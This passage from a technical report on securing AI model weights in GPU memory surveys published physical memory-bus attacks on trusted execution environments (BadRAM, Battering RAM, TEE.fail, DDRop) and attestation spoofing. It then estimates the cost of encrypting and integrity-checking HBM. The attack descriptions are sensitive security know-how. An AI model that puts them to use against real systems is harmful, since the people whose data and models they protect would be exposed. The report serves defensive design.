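| An attacker restores the old blocks | Program | Inspection on | MAC of "on" |

The last row is identical to the first, so the processor cannot detect a problem from memory alone. An attacker can get the same result by discarding the program's writes, which leaves memory as it was in the first row. The processor can detect either attack only if its memory protection includes freshness.

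De Meulemeester and Wilke describe BadRAM, an attack that cost about $10 and required one-time access to a memory module. It made two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The processor blocks an attacker's access to a protected address, but the attacker could use an unprotected address for the same cells to copy the ciphertext and write it back later. This broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD responded with checks for such duplicate addresses.

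Battering RAM showed that these checks were not enough. The attack uses a board that sits on the memory bus and redirects addresses itself. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where most of the team works, says the board costs less than 50 euros and needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. Intel says the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that an attacker could use it against attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

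Redirecting addresses is impractical on DDR5's redesigned command bus. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to leave old data in memory. Its board introduces an error into a write command so that the memory module discards it, then suppresses the alert that would normally reach the processor. The parts cost $159 per board in batches of ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker can install the board in minutes and do the rest in software. The board runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 boards had to slow the bus, which made them easier to notice.

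DDRop affects TDX, SEV-SNP and SGX on servers. The most serious results are on TDX, where trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine may use. The firmware clears a new table by writing empty entries to it. If the board drops those writes, the table still holds old contents that the attacker prepared, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

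In TDX's default mode, they used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and copy its memory as plaintext. They then restored the original ciphertext, so the victim kept running and its attestation status did not change. They also used it to alter the launch measurement, the record of what a virtual machine contained when it started, in a machine of their own, so that a machine with a backdoor passed attestation as a trusted one.

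The second use also works in TDX's stronger mode, which adds a MAC to each block. The MAC stops one virtual machine from tampering with another's memory because each has its own key, but here the attacker alters a virtual machine that runs under the attacker's own key. Intel recommended this mode in 2025 as extra protection against Battering RAM. An HBM design that added a MAC but no freshness would have a similar weakness.

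Attackers can also exploit missing freshness with software alone. In *CacheWarp*, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, a malicious hypervisor interrupts a virtual machine and discards changes still in the processor's cache, so the machine continues with old data.

### Reaching the GPU through attestation

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without attacking a GPU. A customer using a confidential GPU relies on two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. Chuang and colleagues signed a false CPU report with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. A server for Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming documents) and a chat interface for a language model then both passed verification while running with no protection.

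The same method could expose model weights. If a key management service accepted the two reports, it would send the storage key to an ordinary computer, whose owner could then decrypt the weights. Encrypting HBM would not prevent this, because the weights would never need to reach a protected GPU.

The remedy is to tie the key to the chip that the report describes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. In that design, a borrowed GPU report would be of little use if the service encrypted the storage key for that GPU, because only that genuine GPU could decrypt it. A false CPU report does more damage on NVIDIA's current systems, where the confidential virtual machine has full authority over the GPU.

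DDRop makes a genuine CPU, perhaps one of the company's own, sign a false measurement. A company can stop an outsider who has stolen a key from another server by refusing reports from CPUs it does not own, but that may not stop this attack. A dishonest technician could presumably start a virtual machine with a backdoor on an approved server, attach a genuine GPU to it and receive the weights.

### The dispute over physical access

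The vendors do not dispute these findings. They say that such attacks are outside what their products protect against.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Physical access | Motherboard, limited access | Memory slot, with recording equipment | Memory slot, with recording equipment | Memory slot, one brief visit |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
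| Main target | SGX | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to enclave memory | SGX attestation key | Attestation key and application keys | Plaintext from a victim's memory, false reports |
| Vendors' answer | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Falls under the same exclusion |

Intel says it documented the limits of its server encryption in 2021, including that the encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement and told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through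 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

The researchers reply that customers buy these products because they do not want to trust whoever operates the machine. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that they are meant to separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid report, wherever it is. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that an attacker could get the brief physical access required through a data-centre insider, tampering during delivery, or a government order.

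The vendors' published threat models exclude physical attacks, so a buyer who reads them is not misled. But the exclusion removes much of the benefit of memory encryption for a company that rents its servers, because the operator's staff can reach the memory slots. It also matters to a company that owns its data centre but expects a state attacker, since RAND's experts gave such an attacker a 60–80% chance of gaining direct physical access to sensitive systems.

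Existing CPUs will keep their encryption engines, so the remaining defences depend on knowing where a machine is and who controls it. Intel suggests that owners identify their platforms by their attestation certificates. Chuang and colleagues recommend verifying a machine's location, or accepting only specific CPUs in secure places. An AI company can do this more easily than a public blockchain, because it should already have an inventory of the machines that may receive its weights.

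### What carries over to HBM

The four boards work because a memory module plugs into a standard slot. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires, not counting those for error correction, and its contacts are large enough to solder by hand. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, which are a few micrometres wide or less and have no connector. De Meulemeester and Wilke therefore list highly integrated memory and strong cryptography as the two principled defences. They note that integrated memory is inflexible and limits memory size. GPU buyers already accept both drawbacks in return for bandwidth.

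HBM therefore keeps out a technician with a cheap board, even when it stores plaintext. The server attacks show little about what a laboratory could do if it can open a package, because none of the researchers had to open one. Making contact with the wires inside a package is a separate problem, with its own costs and failure rates.

Past estimates of the difficulty of physical attacks are a poor guide. Companies had reassured their users that tapping a memory bus required expensive laboratory equipment, but the price fell from about $170,000 to under $1,000 when someone tried to do it cheaply. HBM may not see a similar drop, because this one depended on standard connectors and second-hand instruments that have no equivalent inside a package. Still, a high cost estimate is weak evidence that an attack is difficult if few people have tried to do it cheaply.

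Deterministic encryption could reduce the number of wires an attacker has to reach. Copying plaintext weights would require nearly every bit, but matching ciphertexts requires only enough bits to tell a few possible values apart. One HBM4 wire carries eight bits of each 32-byte access. If those eight bits all belong to the same 16-byte cipher block, two different values look the same on that wire only about once in 256 times. The attacker would still need to know when the GPU was handling the right data.

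Comparing ciphertexts for matches reveals far more about the changing user data in HBM than about the fixed weights. But the changing data may also reveal something about the weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. Secret keys are the easiest target, as the server attacks that recovered them show. A GPU should therefore never write its identity key, or any value computed from it during signing, to HBM.

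Encryption also leaves addresses visible, because the memory uses them to find the data. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used the unencrypted addresses on a server's memory bus to recover detailed patterns of what a program was reading. On a GPU, such patterns could reveal which parts of a model handle a request, but they would not contain the values of the weights.

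An attacker at the HBM wires would be able to do different things depending on the design:

| HBM protection | By listening | By altering or dropping data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copy weights and user data | Change anything |
| Deterministic encryption | Match repeated values | Corrupt blocks or put old ones back |
| Counter mode with a MAC, but no freshness | See addresses | Put back old blocks together with their counters and MACs |
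| Counter mode with a MAC and freshness | See addresses | Cause an error that the GPU detects |

In the third design, replay can also weaken secrecy, because an attacker who restores an old counter may make the GPU reuse a pad at its next write.

A state may also be able to tamper with packages before delivery and practise on spare GPUs. It would gain more from replay than if HBM held only fixed weights, because GPUs normally keep their page tables there too. These tables determine which program can reach which memory, much like the tables that DDRop corrupted on TDX. Protection against replay is needed most for page tables and other control data, which change while the model runs but take up far less space than the weights.

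## Sizing AES engines for terabytes per second

Jain and colleagues say HBM is left in plaintext because the overhead of encrypting it is "prohibitive", but they cite no measurement. The overhead has four parts: the number of AES engines, the silicon they occupy, the power they draw and the delay they add to each read. Published figures for AES engines are rough, so an estimate of any of these could be wrong by a factor of two or three. That is still accurate enough to distinguish an overhead of 1% from one of 50%.

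### Fixing the bandwidth

The AES engines have to keep up with the memory, and NVIDIA has changed its published bandwidth for Rubin. Its June 2026 datasheet lists 22 TB/s per GPU, but its product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack now lists 19.2 TB/s. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* dates the edit to between 1 and 11 September and reports that the company gave no explanation. The product page also describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs and 800 PB/s of memory bandwidth, which comes to 20 TB/s per GPU, a convenient round number for sizing the engines.

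A chip designer must fix the number of engines on the die long before the memory reaches its final speed. TechRadar relays a report that NVIDIA's target for Rubin rose from 13 TB/s in 2025 to 22 TB/s in January 2026. Engines sized for the first target would have limited the chip to two thirds of the bandwidth it now has. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives 23.3 TB/s for AMD's competing MI455X, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a new Rambus memory controller supports more than 32 TB/s with eight stacks of next-generation HBM4E.

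### Counting the pipelines

AES encrypts each 16-byte block in rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. A small engine reuses the same circuit for each round. An unrolled pipeline has a separate circuit for every round, so it can accept a new block every clock cycle while earlier blocks are still moving through it. At 1.5 GHz, one pipeline encrypts 24 GB/s, so matching 20 TB/s takes about 830 pipelines.

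In practice the number of pipelines is somewhat higher, because each one normally serves a single memory channel. Eight HBM4 stacks have 256 channels, and each carries 75 GB/s when the GPU runs at 19.2 TB/s. Three pipelines per channel would fall just short at 72 GB/s, so each channel needs four, or 1,024 in total. A channel's four pipelines together take in a 64-byte block per cycle, so they could run at just under 1.2 GHz.

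The number of AES engines also depends on the encryption mode. XTS is the standard form of deterministic encryption with the address-dependent value T. Computing T adds one AES operation to the four needed for each 64-byte block, so XTS needs about a quarter more AES capacity. It also needs circuits that run AES in reverse to decrypt. Counter mode only runs AES forwards, so the same pipelines can handle both reads and writes.

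The table applies the simple calculation to several accelerators. Its last column gives the power the engines would draw for each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) they use per bit.

| Accelerator | HBM bandwidth | Pipelines at 1.5 GHz | Power per picojoule per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, eight-GPU HGX board (system total divided by eight) | 16.25 TB/s | 680 | 130 W |
| Rubin, NVL72 rack | 19.2 TB/s | 800 | 154 W |
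| Rubin, June 2026 datasheet | 22 TB/s | 920 | 176 W |
| AMD MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | 970 | 186 W |
| Eight HBM4E stacks | 32 TB/s | 1,330 | 256 W |

A chip company that needs a thousand AES pipelines can license them in bulk as ready-made circuit designs, known as IP cores. Neustadter (2022), in *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption*, describes a Synopsys core that processes up to 4,096 bits per cycle, equivalent to 32 pipelines, and names HBM among its uses. Synopsys rates it at 4 Tb/s at 1 GHz, so about 40 copies would cover Rubin GPU. Rambus' *ICE-IP-338 High-speed Inline Cipher Engine* reaches 2 Tb/s, which would take about 80 copies.

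### Area on the die

CAST's *AES-XTS Storage Encrypt/Decrypt Engine* is one of the few commercial cores with a public gate count. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the smaller version uses 343,934 gates and delivers 160 Gb/s at 1.25 GHz, with a 128-bit or 256-bit key. Reaching 20 TB/s takes 1,000 copies, or 344 million gates. The larger version uses 808,095 gates and delivers 435 Gb/s, which reduces the total to about 297 million gates.

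Rubin uses a 3 nm process, so the figures need converting. Gate counts change little between processes. CAST's smaller core, for example, needs only 25% fewer gates at 7 nm than at 28 nm. Most of the saving in area comes from smaller gates. Chip designers usually count a gate as four transistors, so the engines would have 1.2 to 1.4 billion transistors, about 0.4% of the 336 billion NVIDIA gives for Rubin. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of Rubin's two dies at around 800 mm². At the chip's average density of 210 million transistors per mm², the engines would occupy 6 to 7 mm².

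An older design leads to a similar estimate. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for encrypting the connection to server memory, cites an AES engine that takes 0.15 mm² in a 45 nm process and delivers 53 Gb/s. About 3,000 of these engines would cover Rubin's traffic and take up 450 mm². Processors made at 45 nm held roughly three million transistors per mm², about a seventieth of Rubin's density, so at Rubin's density the engines would take up 6 to 7 mm². Both estimates assume that AES circuits are as dense as the rest of the GPU, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

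Both figures are also optimistic. CAST's figures come from synthesis, which turns a design into gates but doesn't place or wire them on a die. A real chip also needs key storage, spare capacity and MAC circuits, and hardening the engines against power analysis makes them larger still. Tripling the estimate to allow for all this gives about 20 mm², or 1.2% of the two dies.

Each die is already as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, so the engines would displace other circuitry. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its compute cores. If these fill half of the silicon, encryption would take up the area of two to five of them.

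### Power

At 20 TB/s, 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits cross the HBM interface every second, so each picojoule used per bit adds 160 W. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the GPU's power limit as 2.3 kW, up from 1.8 kW.

*SecDDR* calculates that AES engines for one fast DDR5 memory chip would draw 89.3 mW to encrypt 35.2 Gb/s, or 2.5 pJ per bit. At that energy per bit, Rubin's engines would draw 400 W, more than a sixth of the chip's power. But that figure is for 45 nm engines at 1.1 V. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance and to the square of voltage, so lowering the voltage to 0.7 V would cut it to about 1 pJ per bit. Smaller transistors and shorter wires also have less capacitance. If capacitance falls by a factor of two to four, which is a guess, the engines would use 0.25 to 0.5 pJ per bit, or 40 to 80 W. If the original engines used a 128-bit key, moving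 to AES-256 would raise this by up to 40%.

The result is roughly 40 to 110 W, or 2% to 5% of a 2.3 kW limit. Narrowing that range would require measurements of a wide AES pipeline in a 3 nm process. Researchers have measured many small AES engines, in processes from 40 nm to 14 nm, at about 1 to 13 pJ per bit. Those engines are poor guides because they process each block in a narrow circuit over many cycles and are most efficient at voltages too low for a fast GPU.

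*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building security functions into AI chips, uses a different method and gets a higher power estimate. It counts about 75 basic operations per byte for AES-256 with authentication, then divides the total needed to encrypt all 3 TB/s of the H100's HBM traffic by the chip's 8-bit arithmetic rate. The result is about 11% of the GPU's power. On a 700 W GPU, that is almost 80 W for 24 Tb/s, or more than 3 pJ per bit. A modern chip should not need more energy per bit than the 45 nm engines in *SecDDR*, so the 11% is probably too high. This is probably because the estimate assumes each step takes as much energy as general-purpose arithmetic, while an AES circuit performs fixed steps over fixed wires. The report calls the figure an order-of-magnitude estimate and notes that dedicated hardware might do better. The same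 method applied to Rubin's 17.5 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic gives about 9%, or 200 W, which is a reasonable upper limit.

Engineers usually estimate that older generations of HBM use about 4 pJ per bit. At Rubin's bandwidth that would be 640 W, and encryption would add something like a tenth. HBM4 probably uses less energy per bit. In workshop slides from Stanford (2026), a speaker from AMD Research attributes as much as 90% of HBM power to moving data, mostly sideways across the dies.

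Encryption may also raise the memory's energy use slightly. A wire uses most of its energy when its value changes. Stretches of zeros cause few changes, but ciphertext looks random, so about half the wires change at every transfer. The increase should be largest for sparse data and smaller for weights already compressed to four bits, which look fairly random anyway.

At a 100 MW data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, the engines would add 1.6 to 4.4 MW if every GPU ran its memory at full speed. Where electricity limits how many GPUs an operator can run, the extra power would reduce output. The loss is about the size of the 4–8% throughput loss that Chrapek and colleagues measured for confidential computing on the H100, which customers already accept.

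### Delay on each read

With XTS, decryption cannot begin until the ciphertext arrives. A pipeline that does one round per cycle takes 14 cycles for AES-256, or a little over 9 nanoseconds at 1.5 GHz, and 10 cycles for AES-128, or about 7 nanoseconds. Computing T adds no delay because the controller can do it while waiting for the DRAM. Neustadter advertises a delay as low as four cycles. Synopsys lets designers set the number of rounds per cycle. Doing more rounds per cycle reduces the number of cycles but limits the clock speed.

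Counter mode hides nearly all of this delay, but only if the controller already has the counter when it sends the request. The controller has it for weights that share one version number stored on the chip. For data that changes, the counter may itself be in HBM, and fetching it can take longer than the AES computation.

Ten nanoseconds of added delay matters a lot to CPU designers, because a CPU core often has nothing else to do until its data arrives. A GPU runs thousands of threads and switches to another while one waits. It can keep the memory busy if it has enough data in flight, and that amount equals bandwidth times delay. At 20 TB/s, ten more nanoseconds means another 200 KB in flight, which is about 3,100 blocks, or 14 for each streaming multiprocessor. If a GPU read takes 500 nanoseconds from start to finish, about 10 MB is already in flight, and encryption adds 2%.

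NVIDIA notes that each step in generating text uses the output of the previous step, so delays between steps directly reduce the speed a user sees. If a model has 100 layers and each layer needs ten reads in sequence, XTS would add about 10 microseconds to each token (a word or part of a word). A user receiving 100 tokens a second waits 10,000 microseconds for each, so the slowdown would be about 0.1%.

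NVIDIA describes text generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound", so a GPU that loses 10% of its memory bandwidth generates text almost 10% more slowly. The extra traffic for counters and MACs would therefore hurt performance much more than the AES engines would, provided there are enough engines.

Latency thus gives a GPU designer little reason to prefer one mode over the other. With XTS, the chip doesn't have to store and protect counters, but XTS has the weakness that the server attacks exploited. Counter mode avoids that weakness and needs fewer AES circuits.

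### How long one key can serve

Under a single key, AES never gives the same output for two different inputs. Truly random pads would occasionally repeat, so an observer with enough ciphertext could distinguish AES pads from random ones. After q blocks, the observer's advantage over guessing is about q²/2¹²⁹ in counter mode, and the bound for XTS has a similar form. An accelerator at 20 TB/s moves 1.25 × 10¹² AES blocks a second, so this bound is worth checking.

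Only writes count towards it. An observer sees the same ciphertext every time the GPU rereads a block. Filling all 288 GB of Rubin's HBM with weights uses 1.8 × 10¹⁰ blocks, or about 2³⁴, so the advantage is around 2⁻⁶¹. A key that protects only weights could last as long as the service runs.

Users' data is different because the GPU writes it constantly. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts a probability of 2⁻³² for a related limit in AES-GCM. The same threshold here allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ blocks per key.

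| Share of HBM traffic that is writes | Time until the advantage reaches 2⁻³² | Time until 2⁶⁴ blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 minutes | 171 days |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 4.7 years |
| Weights only, written once | Never | Never |

Passing the 2⁻³² mark would not reveal the key, and the leak would stay tiny for a long time, becoming serious only near 2⁶⁴ blocks. Replacing the key means reading all of HBM, decrypting it, and writing it back under a new key, which takes about 30 milliseconds at full speed. Doing this once an hour would take less than 0.001% of the GPU's time. The simplest arrangement is to use one key for weights and another for everything else, and to replace only the second.

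A design that copies a standard protocol unchanged could run into two other limits. AES-GCM allows only 2³² messages per key if the hardware picks its nonces (the values that must never repeat) at random. If every 64-byte block counted as a message, a GPU writing at full speed would reach this limit in 14 milliseconds. The controller should instead build each nonce from the address and a counter, which guarantees uniqueness. The counter must also be wide enough not to run out. A block that the GPU rewrote every 10 nanoseconds would exhaust a 32-bit counter in 43 seconds and a 56-bit counter in 23 years.

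NIST limits each XTS data unit, or separately numbered piece of data, to 2²⁰ AES blocks (16 MiB), and Synopsys supports units up to that size. The limit applies to each unit, not to the total data encrypted under one key. A memory controller that treats every 64-byte block as its own unit is far below this limit.

### Ciphers lighter than AES

Cryptographers have designed several ciphers that are faster or smaller in hardware than AES, some of them specifically for memory.

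| Cipher | Key size | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 bits | Four of AES-256's 14 rounds | Some safety margin, especially against future quantum computers |
| PRINCE | 128 bits | Most of the delay and area | Blocks of only 8 bytes |
| QARMA-128 | 256 bits | Delay, and the separate calculation of T | The long public scrutiny that AES has had |
| Gleeok-256 | 256 bits | Delay | It dates from 2024, and it produces pads only, so it always needs counters |
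| Ascon-AEAD128 | 128 bits | Area, since it encrypts and computes the MAC together | Speed on each block |

PRINCE's 8-byte blocks limit how much data it can safely encrypt under one key. In counter mode, security weakens seriously near 2³² blocks, compared with 2⁶⁴ for AES's 16-byte blocks. A GPU writing at 20 TB/s would reach 2³² PRINCE blocks in under two milliseconds.

QARMA avoids this problem because it is a tweakable cipher. It takes the address as a separate input, so each address in effect gets its own cipher. Its rounds are simpler than those of AES, which keeps the delay short. Arm processors use a member of the same family to protect pointers. If QARMA directly replaced XTS, encryption would still be deterministic.

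Ascon, which NIST published as a standard for small devices in 2025, suits HBM least well. It needs 56 rounds to encrypt and authenticate a 64-byte block, the same number AES-256 needs for encryption alone. Each Ascon round uses a smaller circuit, so Ascon would take less chip area. But it has to process the block's four 16-byte pieces in order, while AES can process them in parallel. The controller also cannot compute the whole pad during the DRAM access, because each part after the first depends on the ciphertext before it.

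None of these ciphers could save much area, because AES takes only about 1% of the die. The stronger argument for them is power, since a cipher that used a third of the energy of AES would save perhaps 30 to 70 W per GPU. But a buyer who expects a state to attack the chip for years has good reason to want the most studied cipher available, with a 256-bit key. Certification schemes for government use also require approved algorithms, and neither QARMA nor Gleeok is approved.

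### Whether the cost is prohibitive

The belief that memory encryption slows GPUs too much comes partly from research that modelled too few AES engines. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) modelled a GPU with six memory controllers, each with one AES engine averaging about 8 GB/s. It limited the number of engines because they take up area, use energy and need cooling, and because designs generally include one per controller. Together the six engines reached 48 GB/s, far below the speed of the graphics memory, and the GPU slowed down badly.

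The same rule on Rubin, with one such engine for each of the 256 channels, would give 2 TB/s, about a tenth of the memory's bandwidth. That slowdown would be prohibitive, but it comes from using only one engine per controller, and chip area doesn't justify that limit. Four full pipelines per channel remove the bottleneck and take up around 1% of the silicon.

Commercial evidence supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't cover HBM. The RTX PRO 6000's encrypted GDDR7 memory runs at up to roughly 1.6 TB/s. By the same arithmetic, the card needs about 67 pipelines, and Rubin would need 12 times as many on a chip with far more silicon. Rambus' *Inline Memory Encryption IP* includes engines that offer both XTS and GCM, with optional protection against power analysis. Design & Reuse carries an announcement of a Rambus engine for network links that reaches 1.6 Tb/s at 3 nm, which is near Rubin's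 process. A hundred of these engines would match the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM.

No maker of an HBM accelerator has clearly stated that its chip encrypts HBM inline, so the case for doing so rests on estimates and on slower memory. The estimates also leave out the engineering work of fitting the engines into an already crowded part of the die, verifying them, and keeping them from limiting the memory controller's clock. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* recommends building encryption engines as separate modules so a company can scale them without redesigning its memory controllers.

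The same article calls it impractical to probe HBM directly, but still recommends encrypting accelerator memory because customers share GPUs. If each customer has a separate key, the data one leaves behind is useless to the next, and the operator doesn't have to spend time wiping it. Vendors could therefore have a commercial motive to encrypt HBM even if they never consider state attackers their responsibility.

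A customer with an RTX PRO 6000 can already test part of the claim by measuring the card's memory bandwidth with confidential mode on and off. A large drop would suggest that the estimates for HBM omit something.

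## Detecting altered and replayed memory with counters and integrity trees

Checking a block's integrity uses memory bandwidth because the controller has to keep MACs and counters in HBM beside the data and fetch them again on later reads. AES encryption adds no such traffic because it does not make the block larger.

### A protected read and a protected write

GPUs usually move data between memory and the on-chip cache in lines of 128 bytes, each made of four 32-byte sectors. Suppose a core needs a line that the cache does not hold. Na, Lee and colleagues, in *Common Counters*, describe the usual sequence, which has five steps:

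1. The controller requests the line from memory and, at the same moment, looks for the line's counter in a small on-chip counter cache.
2. If the counter is there, AES turns the key, address and counter into the pad before the data arrives. Otherwise the controller fetches the block of counters from memory.
3. Counters that came from memory may be old ones, so the controller hashes the block and compares the result with the hash in the node above it in the integrity tree. If that node is not on the chip either, the controller fetches it and checks it against its own parent. The walk stops at the first node already on the chip, which in the worst case is the root.
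4. The controller fetches the line's MAC, recomputes it over the ciphertext, address and counter, and compares the two.
5. It combines the ciphertext with the pad and passes the plaintext to the cache.

The tree covers only the counters. Each MAC depends on its line's counter, so an old line replayed with its old MAC fails the check unless the attacker also restores the old counter, which the tree detects. This tree, called a Bonsai Merkle tree, is much smaller than one covering all the data.

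To write a line, the controller verifies the counter in the same way, adds one, computes a new pad and MAC, and sends out the ciphertext. The hashes above the counter, up to the root, then have to change too. Controllers usually delay these updates until a changed node has to leave the on-chip cache.

Storing a full 8-byte counter for each line would take a lot of space, so most designs split the counters. A group of 128 lines shares one 128-bit major counter, and each line has its own 7-bit minor counter, so the group's counters fit in one 128-byte block. When a minor counter overflows, the controller increments the major counter and re-encrypts the whole group.

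### What this costs on 288 GB of HBM4

With an 8-byte MAC for every 64-byte block, the MACs for 288 GB of data take 36 GB, the capacity of one of Rubin's eight stacks. Doubling the block size halves the MAC storage. The table also includes split counters and a tree whose 128-byte nodes hold 16 hashes each.

| | One MAC per 64 bytes | One MAC per 128 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 36 GB (12.5%) | 18 GB (6.25%) |
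| Counters | 4.5 GB (1.6%) | 2.25 GB (0.8%) |
| Tree | 0.3 GB (0.1%) | 0.15 GB (0.05%) |
| Total | 40.8 GB (14.2%) | 20.4 GB (7.1%) |
| Room left for data on a 288 GB GPU | 252 GB | 269 GB |

Older CPU designs used more memory for this metadata. *LÆGIS*, by Yang and Jog, reports that Intel's SGX reserved 25% of its protected memory for it, about the same as storing an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data.

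The tree takes up little space, but checking it can require many memory reads. One tree over the whole 288 GB would have five levels in memory below the hashes held on the chip. If each of the 256 HBM4 channels had its own tree, each tree would have three levels in memory.

Bandwidth depends on how often the controller finds the MACs, counters and tree nodes it needs in its caches. The next table assumes 128-byte lines, one tree per channel and 20 TB/s of total bandwidth. A MAC fetch reads 32 bytes, the smallest HBM access. A counter or tree fetch reads the full 128-byte block because the hash covers the whole block.

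| Reads | MAC traffic | Counter traffic | Tree traffic | Total added | Data rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs through memory | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 7.1% | 18.7 TB/s |
| Scattered, 90% cache hits | 2.5% | 10% | 1.1% | 13.6% | 17.6 TB/s |
| Scattered, 50% cache hits | 12.5% | 50% | 44% | 106% | 9.7 TB/s |

In long sequential runs, the controller uses every byte of metadata it fetches, so the extra traffic matches the storage overhead. Scattered reads leave most of each fetched counter block unused. The last row is realistic for irregular programs. Abdullah, Zhou and Awad report in *Plutus* that such access patterns can add more than 200% extra bandwidth in bad cases. Writes add more traffic than reads because the controller must also write the changed counters and MACs back to memory.

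### Why a CPU's scheme slows a GPU down

In *PSSM*, Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021) tested a CPU-style scheme on a simulated GPU like NVIDIA's Volta, with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Across 16 benchmark programs, the scheme reduced the GPU's speed by 59% on average, and by 91% on a fluid simulation.

They then changed one thing at a time. Removing the delay of encryption and MAC computation did not help. Unlimited on-chip space for metadata more than doubled the speed, though the GPU still ran 13% slower than an unprotected one. The slowdown therefore comes from metadata traffic, and it is worst for programs that already use most of the memory bandwidth, such as text generation.

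To keep all its memory channels busy, a GPU also sends each consecutive 256-byte piece of data to a different partition, a section of memory with its own controller. The 128 lines that share a counter block are therefore scattered over many partitions, and each partition fetches its own copy of the block. Using larger pieces would avoid this, but in the simulation that change alone reduced performance by 29%, because cores queued for the same partition. PSSM instead numbers the lines within each partition and gives each partition its own counters, tree and root.

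MACs were the largest remaining source of overhead. GPUs often read a single 32-byte sector to save bandwidth, but a MAC over the whole line forces the controller to fetch all four sectors. Using one MAC per sector avoids this but takes four times the space. In the simulation, the extra MAC traffic slowed the GPU more than fetching whole lines did. The slowdown was 42% with an 8-byte MAC per sector and 19% with one per line. Shortening the per-line MAC to 4 bytes reduced its slowdown to 16.8%.

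Researchers disagree about whether a 4-byte MAC is long enough. Yuan and colleagues argue that it is, because a forger has one chance in 2³² and gets only one attempt before the GPU reboots. *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs*, a later paper by Yuan, Awad and colleagues, recommends at least 50 bits, because with fewer an attacker who wrote to all of a 4 GB memory would probably find two lines with the same MAC. This argument overstates the danger, since finding any matching pair is easier than forging a chosen line at a chosen address. Still, a buyer who expects an attack by a state should ask for 8-byte MACs. Having each MAC cover more data saves more bandwidth than shortening it, and doesn't change the forger's odds.

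### Exploiting how GPU programs write

Na and colleagues found that GPU programs tend to write memory evenly. The host loads an array once, or the program rewrites every element the same number of times. In seven real applications, including two image-recognition networks, about 60% of 32 KB chunks had the same write count on every line.

The Common Counters design keeps 15 shared counter values on the chip. A table holds four bits for each 128 KB segment of memory, which either select one of these values or mark the segment as mixed. A 128-byte piece of the table covers 32 MB, whereas a block of ordinary counters covers 16 KB. The whole table would take about 1.1 MB for a Rubin GPU. After each program finishes, the hardware scans the regions that changed. This scanning took less than 0.4% of the running time.

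SHM, a design by Yuan, Awad and colleagues, goes further for read-only data. This data needs encryption and a MAC but no tree, because there is no older version to replay while the program runs. A single on-chip counter covers all of it. Between programs, the host may overwrite the read-only area and an attacker could restore its old contents, so the chip raises the shared counter at that point. If the program writes to a region marked read-only, the hardware returns to separate counters and the tree. SHM also detects data that a program reads in long runs and gives it one MAC per 4 KB page.

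Plutus, by Abdullah and colleagues, skips many MAC fetches. It relies on XTS to scramble any 16-byte piece that an attacker alters. The controller keeps a list of 512 recently verified 32-bit values and accepts a decrypted piece without its MAC if at least three of the piece's four values are on the list. With exact matching, a scrambled piece would pass by chance about once in 2⁶⁷ attempts, or once in 2⁵⁵ if the hardware ignores the lowest four bits of each value. Plutus also adds a layer of very small counters with its own small tree, since most lines change only a few times.

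Plutus depends on values repeating, so it may work poorly on model weights. Eight 4-bit weights fill one 32-bit value, so repeats should be rarer than in the scientific and graph programs used in its original evaluation.

### Exploiting the schedule of a neural network

In a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built only for neural networks, the compiler fixes in advance when each tile (a block of an array) goes to memory. Trusted software can therefore derive a tile's version number from its place in that schedule.

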